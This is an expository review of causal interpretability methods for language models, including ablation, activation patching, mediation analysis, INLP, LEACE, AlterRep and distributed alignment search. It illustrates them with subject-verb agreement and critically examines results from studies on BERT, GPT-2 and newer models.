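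Zero has no special meaning for a model, so setting a value to zero can disrupt later layers even if the value carries little information. For example, if one number in a head's output is always between 9 and 11, later layers may rely on it being near 10. Mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average, avoids this problem, but the average may be a value that the model never produces. If a number is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, its average may be close to 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, favours resample ablation because the replacement values come from real text and so tend to disturb the model less.

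Ablation also doesn't show why a component matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Removing a component might prevent the correct answer because the component identifies the landmark, detects that the text is in English, or detects that the sentence is about a location. Activation patching can distinguish between these possibilities.

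### Activation patching

Activation patching is the method from the earlier agreement example, in which a researcher copies a hidden state from one run into another. Here the copy goes from the plural run into the singular one:

1. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save its hidden states. This is the clean run.
2. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet". This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" again, but replace the hidden state of "cabinet" after layer 5 with the one saved from the clean run. Then compute the remaining layers as usual. This is the patched run.

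After each run, the researcher subtracts the model's score for "is" from its score for "are", which gives the logit difference. Suppose it is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +1.5 in the patched run. A difference of +3 means that "are" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "is". The recovery is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

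Copying one hidden state therefore moved the model three quarters of the way from preferring "is" to preferring "are". A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a layer profile of causal effects.

Some values in this profile are the same for any next-token model. At layer 0, the two runs differ at only one token, which is "keys" in one and "key" in the other, so patching that token gives a recovery of 1 and patching "cabinet" gives 0. After the last layer, the model computes its scores from the hidden state of "cabinet" alone, so the two values swap. Only the values at the layers in between, where the recovery moves from one token to the other, give information about how the model handles agreement.

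Patching the hidden states of all the tokens at once gives a recovery of 1 at every layer, so it doesn't distinguish the layers either. To measure what layer 5 itself contributes, a researcher should patch the layer's update to the residual stream rather than the hidden state.

Patching can detect only what differs between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a patch from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model processes the landmark, while a patch from the Italian version of the original sentence tests where it stores the language. Comparing levels of language therefore requires several sets of minimal pairs, such as one in which the inputs differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural and another in which they differ only in how two sentences are related.

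### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers can patch in either direction. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, called noising, tests whether the clean activations are necessary to maintain it. Resample ablation with a minimal pair is the same as noising.

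The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose that heads A and B both carry the subject's number to "cabinet":

| How later layers use the heads | Clean output of A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted output of A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| They need both A and B | No effect | The model stops preferring "are" |
| Either A or B is enough | The model prefers "are" again | No effect |

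When two attention heads, A and B, contribute to the same behavior, patching only A can fail to show that A matters. If later layers need both heads, restoring A's clean activation in a corrupted run (denoising) does not recover the behavior. If either head is enough, putting A's corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) does not disrupt it. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore overlook a component that matters.

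Denoising can also make a late layer seem responsible for computation done in earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to bring back "Prize", because that activation already includes the information the head copied in the clean run. Likewise, full recovery from patching "cabinet" at a late layer may depend on computation done in earlier layers.

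*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends combining patching with ablation, new sets of prompts, and control patches that copy unrelated hidden states. The control patches matter because almost any large change to a model can alter its output.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes interventions in terms from statistics. Suppose a drug for a disease causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In a language model, a change to the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

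For "The keys to the cabinet", let y be the probability of "is" divided by the probability of "are". Three effects follow:

- The total effect is the relative change in y when the researcher replaces "keys" with "key".
- The indirect effect is the relative change in y when the phrase stays the same but one component takes the value it would have had with "key".
- The direct effect is the relative change in y when the phrase changes but the component keeps its original value.

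The relative change is the new y divided by the old y, minus 1. With the logit differences above, y is e⁻³ (about 0.05) for "keys" and e³ (about 20) for "key", so the total effect is e⁶ − 1, or about 402. If changing one component lowers the logit difference from +3 to +1.5, its indirect effect is e^1.5 − 1, or about 3.5. This is less than 1 per cent of the total effect, although the change has moved the logit difference a quarter of the way from +3 to −3. A component with a small indirect effect on this scale can therefore be important.

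In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used these measures to study agreement in five sizes of GPT-2 and two other models. They generated 300 prompts for each type of sentence. In some types, the verb came directly after its subject, as in "The athlete confuses". In others, adverbs or a phrase separated them, as in "The mother behind the cars approves".

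They changed one neuron at a time and averaged the indirect effects of the top 5 per cent of neurons in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects in GPT-2 kept rising towards the top layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. GPT-2 with random weights showed almost no effect above layer 0, so the pattern comes from training.

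Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has one mechanism for adjacent subjects and verbs and another for separated ones. But a single mechanism could produce both patterns if they changed the neurons at the subject's position. When the subject is the last token, its hidden state determines the prediction directly, so even the top layer matters. When another word follows, the subject's hidden state after the last layer cannot affect the prediction, which would explain the drop to zero.

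This would also fit the results for XLNet, which showed the second pattern for every type of sentence. XLNet normally makes its prediction at a placeholder after the text, so the subject is never the token where it predicts the verb. Patching the last token as well as the subject would help distinguish the two explanations.

One grammatical rule produced two different layer profiles in the same model, so a peak layer for "agreement" means little unless the type of sentence is also specified. The effects were also spread over more layers in larger versions of GPT-2, which makes it less plausible that only a few layers handle agreement in those models.

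### How the corruption and the output measure change the profile

Some researchers corrupt an input by swapping in a different real phrase, and others add random noise to the embeddings of the important words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two approaches on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. It used 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers at the last token of the subject.

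With noise, the profile had a clear peak around layer 16, which fits an influential earlier claim that the early-middle layers recall facts. The peak was barely noticeable with a real replacement. Across window sizes, it was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a different model, replacement gave the sharper profile.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information. They tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the answer normally put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they attended almost equally to "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). With a real name in its place, they kept their usual pattern but attended to "John" instead of "Mary". Restoring an earlier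 group of heads brought the logit difference back completely after a replacement (a recovery of 1.04) but only about halfway after noise (0.49).

The output measure also affects the result. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of patching the last token of the subject with the effect of patching its middle tokens. These are the ratios:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
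|---|---|---|
| Real replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption, probability makes the last token seem more important, while the logit difference gives more weight to the middle tokens. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, restoring such a component can lower it by at most 0.03, however strong the component is, whereas the logit difference has no such limit.

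Patching a window of several layers together can also exaggerate a peak. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' individual effects, respectively. A window also makes it harder to tell which layer is responsible for the effect. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting the prompt by replacing tokens with other real tokens, measuring effects by logit difference, and patching single layers before trying a window.

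These results weaken layer claims based on one causal profile, since a peak that disappears under a reasonable alternative method is weak evidence of where a model does something. The agreement example meets most of the recommendations. "Key" is a real word that differs from "keys" only in number, whereas noise would also remove the information that the sentence is about keys.

### Deleting and swapping layers

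Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested whether models need all their layers and need them in the original order. They either skipped one layer or swapped the order of two neighbouring layers in four sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, using one million tokens of varied text. Other parts of the study also included Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi models.

The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions. That range evidently excludes the first layer, because skipping or moving it ruined every model's output. The last layer was also important, although GPT-2 largely kept its predictions when the last two layers were swapped. The middle layers were the most robust, and swapping two of them did less damage than deleting one.

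Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages, based on these results and several other measurements:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines fragments and neighbouring words into units such as names | Interventions on the first layer ruin the output; early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of meaning | Probes for word sense are most accurate in the middle layers; next-word predictions are still vague |
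| Prediction ensembling | Turns the features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common near the end |

They applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state at each layer, as if the model ended there, to see how vague the predictions were. The word-sense probe's task was to determine whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences.

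The interventions support only part of this account. They show that the layers at both ends of the model differ from those in the middle, but the evidence for the boundaries between the other stages comes from probes, attention weights and the properties of neurons. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may follow a different path.

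The swaps of neighbouring layers are evidence against a strict pipeline, in which each layer needs the result of the one before. They are compatible with broad bands of layers, because two neighbouring layers usually belong to the same band. Swapping layers from different bands would be a better test of the bands.

A middle layer can also matter for syntax even if removing it barely affects predictions on ordinary text. Many next tokens are easy to predict from the last few words, so a layer that matters only for sentences with attractors could have little effect on average performance. Later layers may also compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair.

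The proposed stages also do not progress from smaller to larger units of language. The early layers handle words and short phrases, as most theories predict, but the last two stages involve choosing the next token rather than handling a larger unit. If Lad and colleagues are right, the deepest layers are unlikely to be where the model handles discourse.

### Punctuation and logical rules

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, compared GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. The models answered short logic questions, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with true, false or unknown. At first they got only 27 to 45 per cent right, so the researchers trained them on the task until they reached 93 to 96 per cent.

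One experiment zeroed the hidden states of full stops and question marks at a given layer to test whether they were necessary. Another zeroed the hidden states of all other tokens to test whether the punctuation was sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's.

Part of the GPT-2 result probably follows from the experiment's design. If GPT-2 gives its answer at the question mark, which ends the prompt, then zeroing the question mark's hidden state after the last layer must destroy the answer, and zeroing all the other hidden states after that layer cannot harm it.

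Patching gave better evidence that full stops can summarise a sentence. The researchers replaced the hidden state of the first full stop with one from another text, then asked about the first sentence of that other text. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the other text was just over 20 per cent in most layers but rose to about 60 per cent at layer 4. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while patching had little effect in Gemma. In DeepSeek, information from a whole sentence seems to reach a single token within the first sixth of the layers, which is earlier than expected if the middle layers handle sentences.

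Chauhan and colleagues also patched words inside logical rules. In "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the hidden state of "happy" with that of "great" and asked whether Dave was great. In "All blue things are nice", they did the same with "nice". They measured how often the model answered as if the rule contained the new word:

| Model | "If" rules, first layer | "If" rules, where the score falls | "All" rules |
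|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 50% | down to about 5% by layer 6 | about 40% or more in every layer |
| DeepSeek | about 30% | around layer 4 | about 40% or more, and flat |
| Gemma | about 25% | around layer 7 | about 40% or more, and flat |

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models finish processing an "if" rule early but return to an "all" rule in every layer. The flat scores are doubtful evidence for this. If a model gives its answer at the end of the question, the hidden state of "nice" after the last layer can no longer affect that answer. A score of 40 per cent there would have to come from answers the model would have given without the patch. Since the scores in DeepSeek and Gemma are flat across all layers, the patch may have had no effect on "all" rules at any layer. Reporting the same score without a patch would show whether it did.

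The results for "if" rules are more convincing because the score does fall. They show roughly when the information has left the patched word, but not when the model applies the rule. The information has left halfway through GPT-2 but only a sixth of the way through DeepSeek, which is still hard to reconcile with a fixed depth for sentence-level processing in all models. The cause of the difference is uncertain because the researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights but used a lighter method for the other two models.

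Chauhan and colleagues also report that the middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma are hard to replace, which seems to contradict Lad and colleagues. However, Chauhan and colleagues overwrote one layer's activations with those of another, sometimes distant, layer, whereas Lad and colleagues ran neighbouring layers in a different order. Logic questions may also depend on particular layers more than ordinary text does.

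### From sentiment words to context

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) used patching in GPT-2 small to test a theory that the model processes sentiment in two stages. Early layers would detect positive and negative words, and middle layers would adjust for context, as when "not" reverses the meaning of "good". Hatua trained a linear probe on the final layer to classify sentiment, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and measured how much each patch changed the probe's prediction.

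For single words, Hatua patched activations between sentences that differed only in a positive or negative word. The effect at that word was strongest in layers 0 to 3, peaking at layer 0. This fits the theory, but the design nearly guarantees it. When two sentences differ in one word, that word's hidden state at layer 0 contains the whole difference, and its influence can only decline as the information spreads to other tokens.

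To test how GPT-2 handles context, Hatua used 8,000 pairs of sentences covering negation, sarcasm, intensifiers such as "extremely", and other types. Most types had their largest effect at layer 11, the last of the 12 (counting from 0), and some had it in layers 0 to 2. None had it in layers 4 to 7, where the theory predicted it. Hatua concluded that GPT-2 handles most kinds of context together in its late layers.

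Looking only at the peaks understates the contribution of the middle layers. Layers 4 to 7 accounted for 39 per cent of the total effect, compared with 46 per cent for layers 8 to 11 and 15 per cent for layers 0 to 3. The contribution rises gradually with depth, so there is no clear boundary between two stages. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It describes 14 types of context but reports results for 15, and it gives the share that peak at layer 11 as both 57 and 53 per cent.

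A more serious problem is that one of the "contextual" types replaces a strongly positive word with a strongly negative one, such as "incredible" with "abysmal". This type peaked at layer 11, but the same kind of replacement peaked at layer 0 in the experiment on single words, so the location seems to depend on the set-up as well as on the linguistic property. The probe may contribute, because it reads the final layer directly and so may respond most strongly to changes just below it. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to words such as "good" and "bad" would avoid relying on a probe.

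If the late peaks hold up with a better measure, they would support a broad move from single words to context. But they would not be evidence of a finer order of linguistic scales, because simple negation, which works within a phrase, peaked at the same layer as sarcasm, which can depend on the whole situation.

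## Changing one linguistic property inside a layer

Copying a whole hidden state from one run into another changes everything that differs between the two inputs. To test a single property, such as the number of the subject, researchers edit only the part of the hidden state that carries it. The method is called causal probing, and it usually has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property at one layer. The probe's weights pick out a direction in the hidden state.
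2. Change the hidden state along that direction and leave the rest alone.
3. Let the model compute the remaining layers, and measure the change in its output.
4. Repeat the experiment with random directions as a control.

If editing the probe's direction has a much larger effect than editing random ones, the output probably depends on information carried in that direction.

### Erasing a property by repeated projection

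A linear probe for number multiplies the hidden state h by a list of weights w and predicts "plural" if the result is positive. It ignores any part of h that is at right angles to w. Subtracting the part that lies along w therefore leaves the probe with nothing to go on:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose each hidden state contains only two numbers. The probe's weights are (3, 4), the hidden state of "keys" is (2, 1) and that of "key" is (−1, 0.5). The probe's score for "keys" is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and ‖w‖² is 3² + 4² = 25. The edit subtracts 10/25 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. For "key", whose score is −1, the same formula gives (−0.88, 0.66), and the new score is also 0.

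The two edited states are still easy to tell apart. A new probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) would give "keys" a score of 1 and "key" a score of −1.1. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which addresses this by repeating the removal. INLP trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and continues until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

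In the example, a second round would remove the only direction left and reduce both words to (0, 0). Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they can go through more rounds before reaching zero, but every round can remove other information along with the property. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that repeated projection also shrinks the vectors, eventually to zero.

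INLP removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. When Ravfogel and colleagues used it to erase gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent. Later layers may be able to use the remaining information, so if erasing a property has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model does not use it.

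### LEACE

The example needed a second round because the probe's weights did not point along (3, 0.5), the difference between the two words' hidden states. Removing that direction would have made the two states identical in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tried a similar shortcut on gender in word vectors. A single projection based on group averages worked about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

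*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, provides a formula that also takes into account how hidden states vary in other ways:

h′ = h − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. The formula works from right to left:

1. Subtract the average from the hidden state.
2. Multiply by Σ^−½, which rescales the space so that hidden states vary equally in every direction.
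3. Apply P, which keeps only the part that separates the labels.
4. Multiply by Σ^½ to undo the rescaling, and subtract the result from the original hidden state.

LEACE does not require training a probe, because the averages and covariances are enough. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, it removes at most one direction.

LEACE guarantees that the hidden states have zero covariance with the property on the data used to calculate the formula. On that data, a linear classifier trained with a standard loss then cannot beat one that ignores the hidden state. LEACE also changes the hidden states less, in average squared distance, than any other eraser that only multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. Like INLP, it does not stop a nonlinear classifier from recovering the property.

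The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, so it may fail within parts of it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this global erasure from erasure within each class of a task. For example, if the layer encodes number in opposite directions for subjects and objects, number could become unreadable across all nouns but remain readable among subjects. A study of agreement should therefore check the erasure on subjects separately.

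### Flipping a property

Flipping a property is a more demanding test than erasing it. If a model loses all information about the subject's number, it should choose correctly between "is" and "are" about half the time. If an edit makes a singular subject look plural, the model should be wrong nearly every time. General damage is unlikely to produce such consistent errors.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) proposed AlterRep in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. The method uses INLP to find several directions, then gives the hidden state's component along each direction the sign of the desired value and multiplies it by a constant, α. In the example, the component of "keys" along the probe's direction is (1.2, 1.6). With α = 1, AlterRep replaces this with (−1.2, −1.6), so the hidden state becomes (−0.4, −2.2) and the probe's score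 changes from 10 to −10. With α = 4, the value used in the main experiments, the score would be −40.

Those experiments concerned relative clauses in BERT. In "The skater the officers love [verb] happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". The researchers edited the hidden state at the missing verb so that it encoded a position inside the clause. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, it should become more likely to choose a verb that agrees with "officers". The sentences used to learn the directions had only past-tense verbs. Most English verbs have the same past-tense form in the singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode number directly.

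Probes could detect the clause boundary at every layer, but only edits in the middle layers changed agreement as the grammar predicts. In BERT-base, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types. This suggests the model represents relative clauses as a general category, not just as particular word patterns.

AlterRep guarantees that all the probes behind its directions will assign the chosen value to the edited state, but the model may never produce such a state on its own. A score of −40 is far outside the range of the two words in the example, and later layers may react to the unusual size of the edit as well as to its meaning.

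### Swapping a learned subspace

Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds directions by their effect on the output instead of training a probe. It uses pairs of inputs, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". The researcher chooses a layer, a token and a number of directions, k, and then swaps the hidden state's components along those directions:

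h′ = h_keys + RᵀR (h_key − h_keys)

The k rows of R are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Training adjusts only R, not the model's weights, so that the swap makes the model prefer "is" as often as possible. The researcher then tests the swap on new pairs.

With the single direction (0.6, 0.8) from the worked example, the swap would change "keys" from (2, 1) to (0.68, −0.76), giving it a probe score of −1, the same as "key". This edit is gentler than a reflection with α = 4 because the new component comes from a real input, but the model may still never produce this combination of old and new components.

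Success on new pairs is evidence that the chosen subspace can control the output. But the model may not normally use that subspace, because the search may find a dormant direction that affects the output only when someone edits it. The method also needs pairs of inputs for which the researcher knows how the output should change, whereas a probe needs only labelled examples.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether BERT's word predictions depend on the properties that probes can detect. They erased six properties from BERT-base's final hidden states and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

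In the first version of the experiment, the word was visible in the input, so BERT only had to reproduce it. It did this correctly 94 per cent of the time before any edit. The accuracies below are in per cent:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
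| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows show the clearest gap between what probes can read and what the model uses. Probes detected phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59 per cent expected from always guessing the most common label, yet erasing this information did not make word prediction any worse at all. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer and no longer use it at the end.

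The drop to 7.1 per cent is much weaker evidence for syntactic relations than it seems, because INLP removed 96 per cent of the available directions, and removing as many random ones was almost as harmful. The evidence for part of speech is more convincing, because erasing its 12 classes lowered performance by 28 points more than the random control did.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance. They print a Spearman correlation of 8.5, although correlations cannot exceed 1. Recomputing it from their table, with importance measured by the total drop in word prediction, gives about −0.09, which fits their p-value of 0.871. But the total drop includes all the damage from removing hundreds of directions. Counting only the damage beyond that of the random control gives a correlation of about 0.58. With only six properties, neither figure is reliably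 different from zero. The phrase-boundary result is therefore better evidence than the correlation for the claim that a property can be readable but unimportant.

As another control, the researchers tested whether erasure had removed more than the intended property. They added the correct labels back to the edited hidden states and retrained the output step. Word prediction recovered to between 92 and 97 per cent for every property except syntactic relations, for which it reached only 74 per cent. This supports the other results, although the retraining itself can raise accuracy by 3 or 4 points.

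The second version of the experiment hid the word, as in BERT's training, and BERT had to predict it from context. Its accuracy was 57 per cent before any edit. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced this to 33 per cent, compared with 55 after random removal. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words, from 78 to 4 per cent for conjunctions and from 82 to 17 for determiners, while for nouns it fell only from 43 to 34. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

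Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at each layer in turn. The most important layers differed between the two versions:

| Property | Word hidden | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | Around layer 3, and layer 12 | Layer 11 (41 points lost) |
| Named entity | Layer 4 | Layer 11 (31 points lost) |
| Start of a phrase | Layers 5 and 7 | – |
| End of a phrase | Layer 6 | – |

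When the word is visible, part of speech matters most near the top, whereas the pipeline theory puts it near the bottom. But later layers can partly undo an early erasure. Probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points on part of speech after an erasure in one of the first seven layers, compared with 17 to 46 points after an erasure in the upper layers. The late peak may therefore be partly because fewer layers are left to recover the information.

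The results for hidden words fit the theory somewhat better, because part of speech matters early, but they don't fit its full order, in which phrases come before named entities. The number of directions removed varied between properties, so comparing effect sizes is risky.

### Grammatical number at the subject and the verb

In BERT, an edit at the same layer can have a large effect on agreement at one token and none at another. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used INLP to erase number either at the subject or at the hidden verb that BERT had to predict. They tested BERT-base on sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the drop in agreement accuracy, in percentage points:

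| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased at the subject | 32 | 32 | 27 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased at the verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Above layer 0, removing the same number of random directions lowered the score by at most 1 point. The effects are therefore specific to the directions that encode grammatical number, at least compared with random directions.

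A probe could read whether a noun was singular or plural almost perfectly at every layer of BERT. But from layer 9 onwards, erasing this information at the subject made no difference to BERT's choice of verb. That choice no longer depended on the copy at the subject, even though the probe could still read it.

At layers 7 and 8, erasing number at either position does little damage. The information could be at both positions, so that either copy is enough, or at some other token. To study how number reaches the verb, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the verb from attending directly to the subject in layers 6 to 10, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they stopped every token from attending to the subject in layers 2 to 8, it fell by up to 40 points. Much of the information about number therefore seems to reach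 the verb through other tokens. An attention metric that measured only how strongly the verb attends to the subject would miss most of this route.

BERT also encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the directions learned from verbs at the subject did no harm, and erasing those learned from nouns at the hidden verb had little effect. An edit can therefore fail even if a token carries the information, because the edit uses the wrong directions for that token.

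Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, flipped number instead of erasing it. They used eight INLP directions learned from subjects and the formula

h′ = h − α Σ λ_j b_j

where b_j is one of the directions, at right angles to the others and with length 1, and λ_j is the hidden state's component along it. With α = 1 this erases number, and with α = 2 it produces a mirror image. Their strongest results used α = 5, which reverses each component and makes it four times as large.

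Before the edit, BERT-base chose the correct verb 91.7 per cent of the time. When Hao and Linzen edited all tokens at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6 per cent of the time. Editing only the subject at that layer reduced accuracy to 57.5 per cent, so a large part of the relevant information was at other tokens. They found similar results in 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

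Where the model encoded the subject's number depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. Editing that word alone in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero, and number remained tied to the subject until layer 9. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Editing the subject alone had no effect, nor did editing both the subject and "admires".

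Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads number across tokens when a sentence has more than one clue. Lasri and colleagues' finding suggests that the last edit may also have failed because its directions came from nouns and left the number of "admires" intact. Still, editing all tokens at layer 8 worked much better than editing the subject, which supports some spreading.

At layers 10 to 12, the directions learned from subjects had no effect even when Hao and Linzen edited every token. They then learned new directions from the main verb's position and used them to edit only that position at layer 12, which reduced accuracy to 7.6 per cent. Number still controlled the output at layer 12, so the original null result had been due to the choice of directions.

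A study that edited only subjects would place agreement in BERT's lower half, and one that edited only verbs would place it near the top. Both results would be correct for the tokens tested, so a causal claim about a layer has to specify the token and ideally the type of sentence. The relative-clause experiment, for example, edited only the missing verb, so its middle-layer result applies to that position and may not hold for the words inside the clause.

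### Edits in newer models

The dependence on token position also appears in models other than BERT. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions such as which month comes four months after May. They changed the starting month by adding the difference between two months' average hidden states. Edits at the month's own token worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Similar edits at the last token, aimed at the predicted month, worked mainly in the last third.

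As in activation patching, the architecture guarantees that the effect moves to the last token by the final layer. But it doesn't determine where the switch happens, so a similar switch point in three model families is informative. The task is arithmetic with months, and the switch could happen at a different depth for grammatical agreement.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features. Removing plural features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and the reverse edit also worked. Singular features were less effective. Solinsky and Pakhomov report similar results for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

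Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks the plural and represents the singular as the absence of that mark. If so, erasing and flipping are sometimes the same operation. Erasing the mark from "keys" would make the model predict "is", rather than leave "is" and "are" about equally likely. A researcher who expects erasure to reduce accuracy to chance could then misread the result. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that some of the readable number features on plural nouns in Pythia-70M do not affect the verb.

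### Complete edits and selective edits

An edit should change all of the target property and nothing else, but these aims can conflict. Removing more directions is less likely to leave some of the property behind but more likely to remove other information. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) similarly warns that more powerful nonlinear edits may be more complete but cause more collateral damage.

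Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this trade-off. They trained separate validation probes on data that the edits had not used, then applied them to the hidden states before and after each edit. Completeness is how closely the validation probe's prediction for the target property matches the intended result. Selectivity is how little the prediction for another property changes. (This differs from the selectivity of a probe, which compares real and arbitrary labels.)

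Suppose an edit is meant to make the subject plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is 0.9. Suppose also that the probability that a nearby noun is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The change is 0.2, and the largest possible change would have been 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × 0.9 × 0.78 / (0.9 + 0.78) ≈ 0.83

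An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but incomplete, so it gets a low score.

Canby and colleagues used agreement in BERT to compare six methods, including INLP, AlterRep and three nonlinear ways of flipping a property. No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits were more reliable in the early and middle layers, and linear ones in the later layers. Methods that flipped number were far more reliable than those that erased it, and the more reliable methods changed BERT's predictions more. The comparison did not include LEACE or distributed alignment search.

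An edit may work more reliably at some layers than at others, which can distort a causal layer profile. If a linear edit has little effect at layer 4 and a large one at layer 11, the model may depend more on the property at layer 11, or the edit may work better there. Reporting completeness and selectivity at each layer would help distinguish these possibilities. Canby and colleagues made edits only at the position of the missing verb, so the pattern they found across layers may not apply to subjects.

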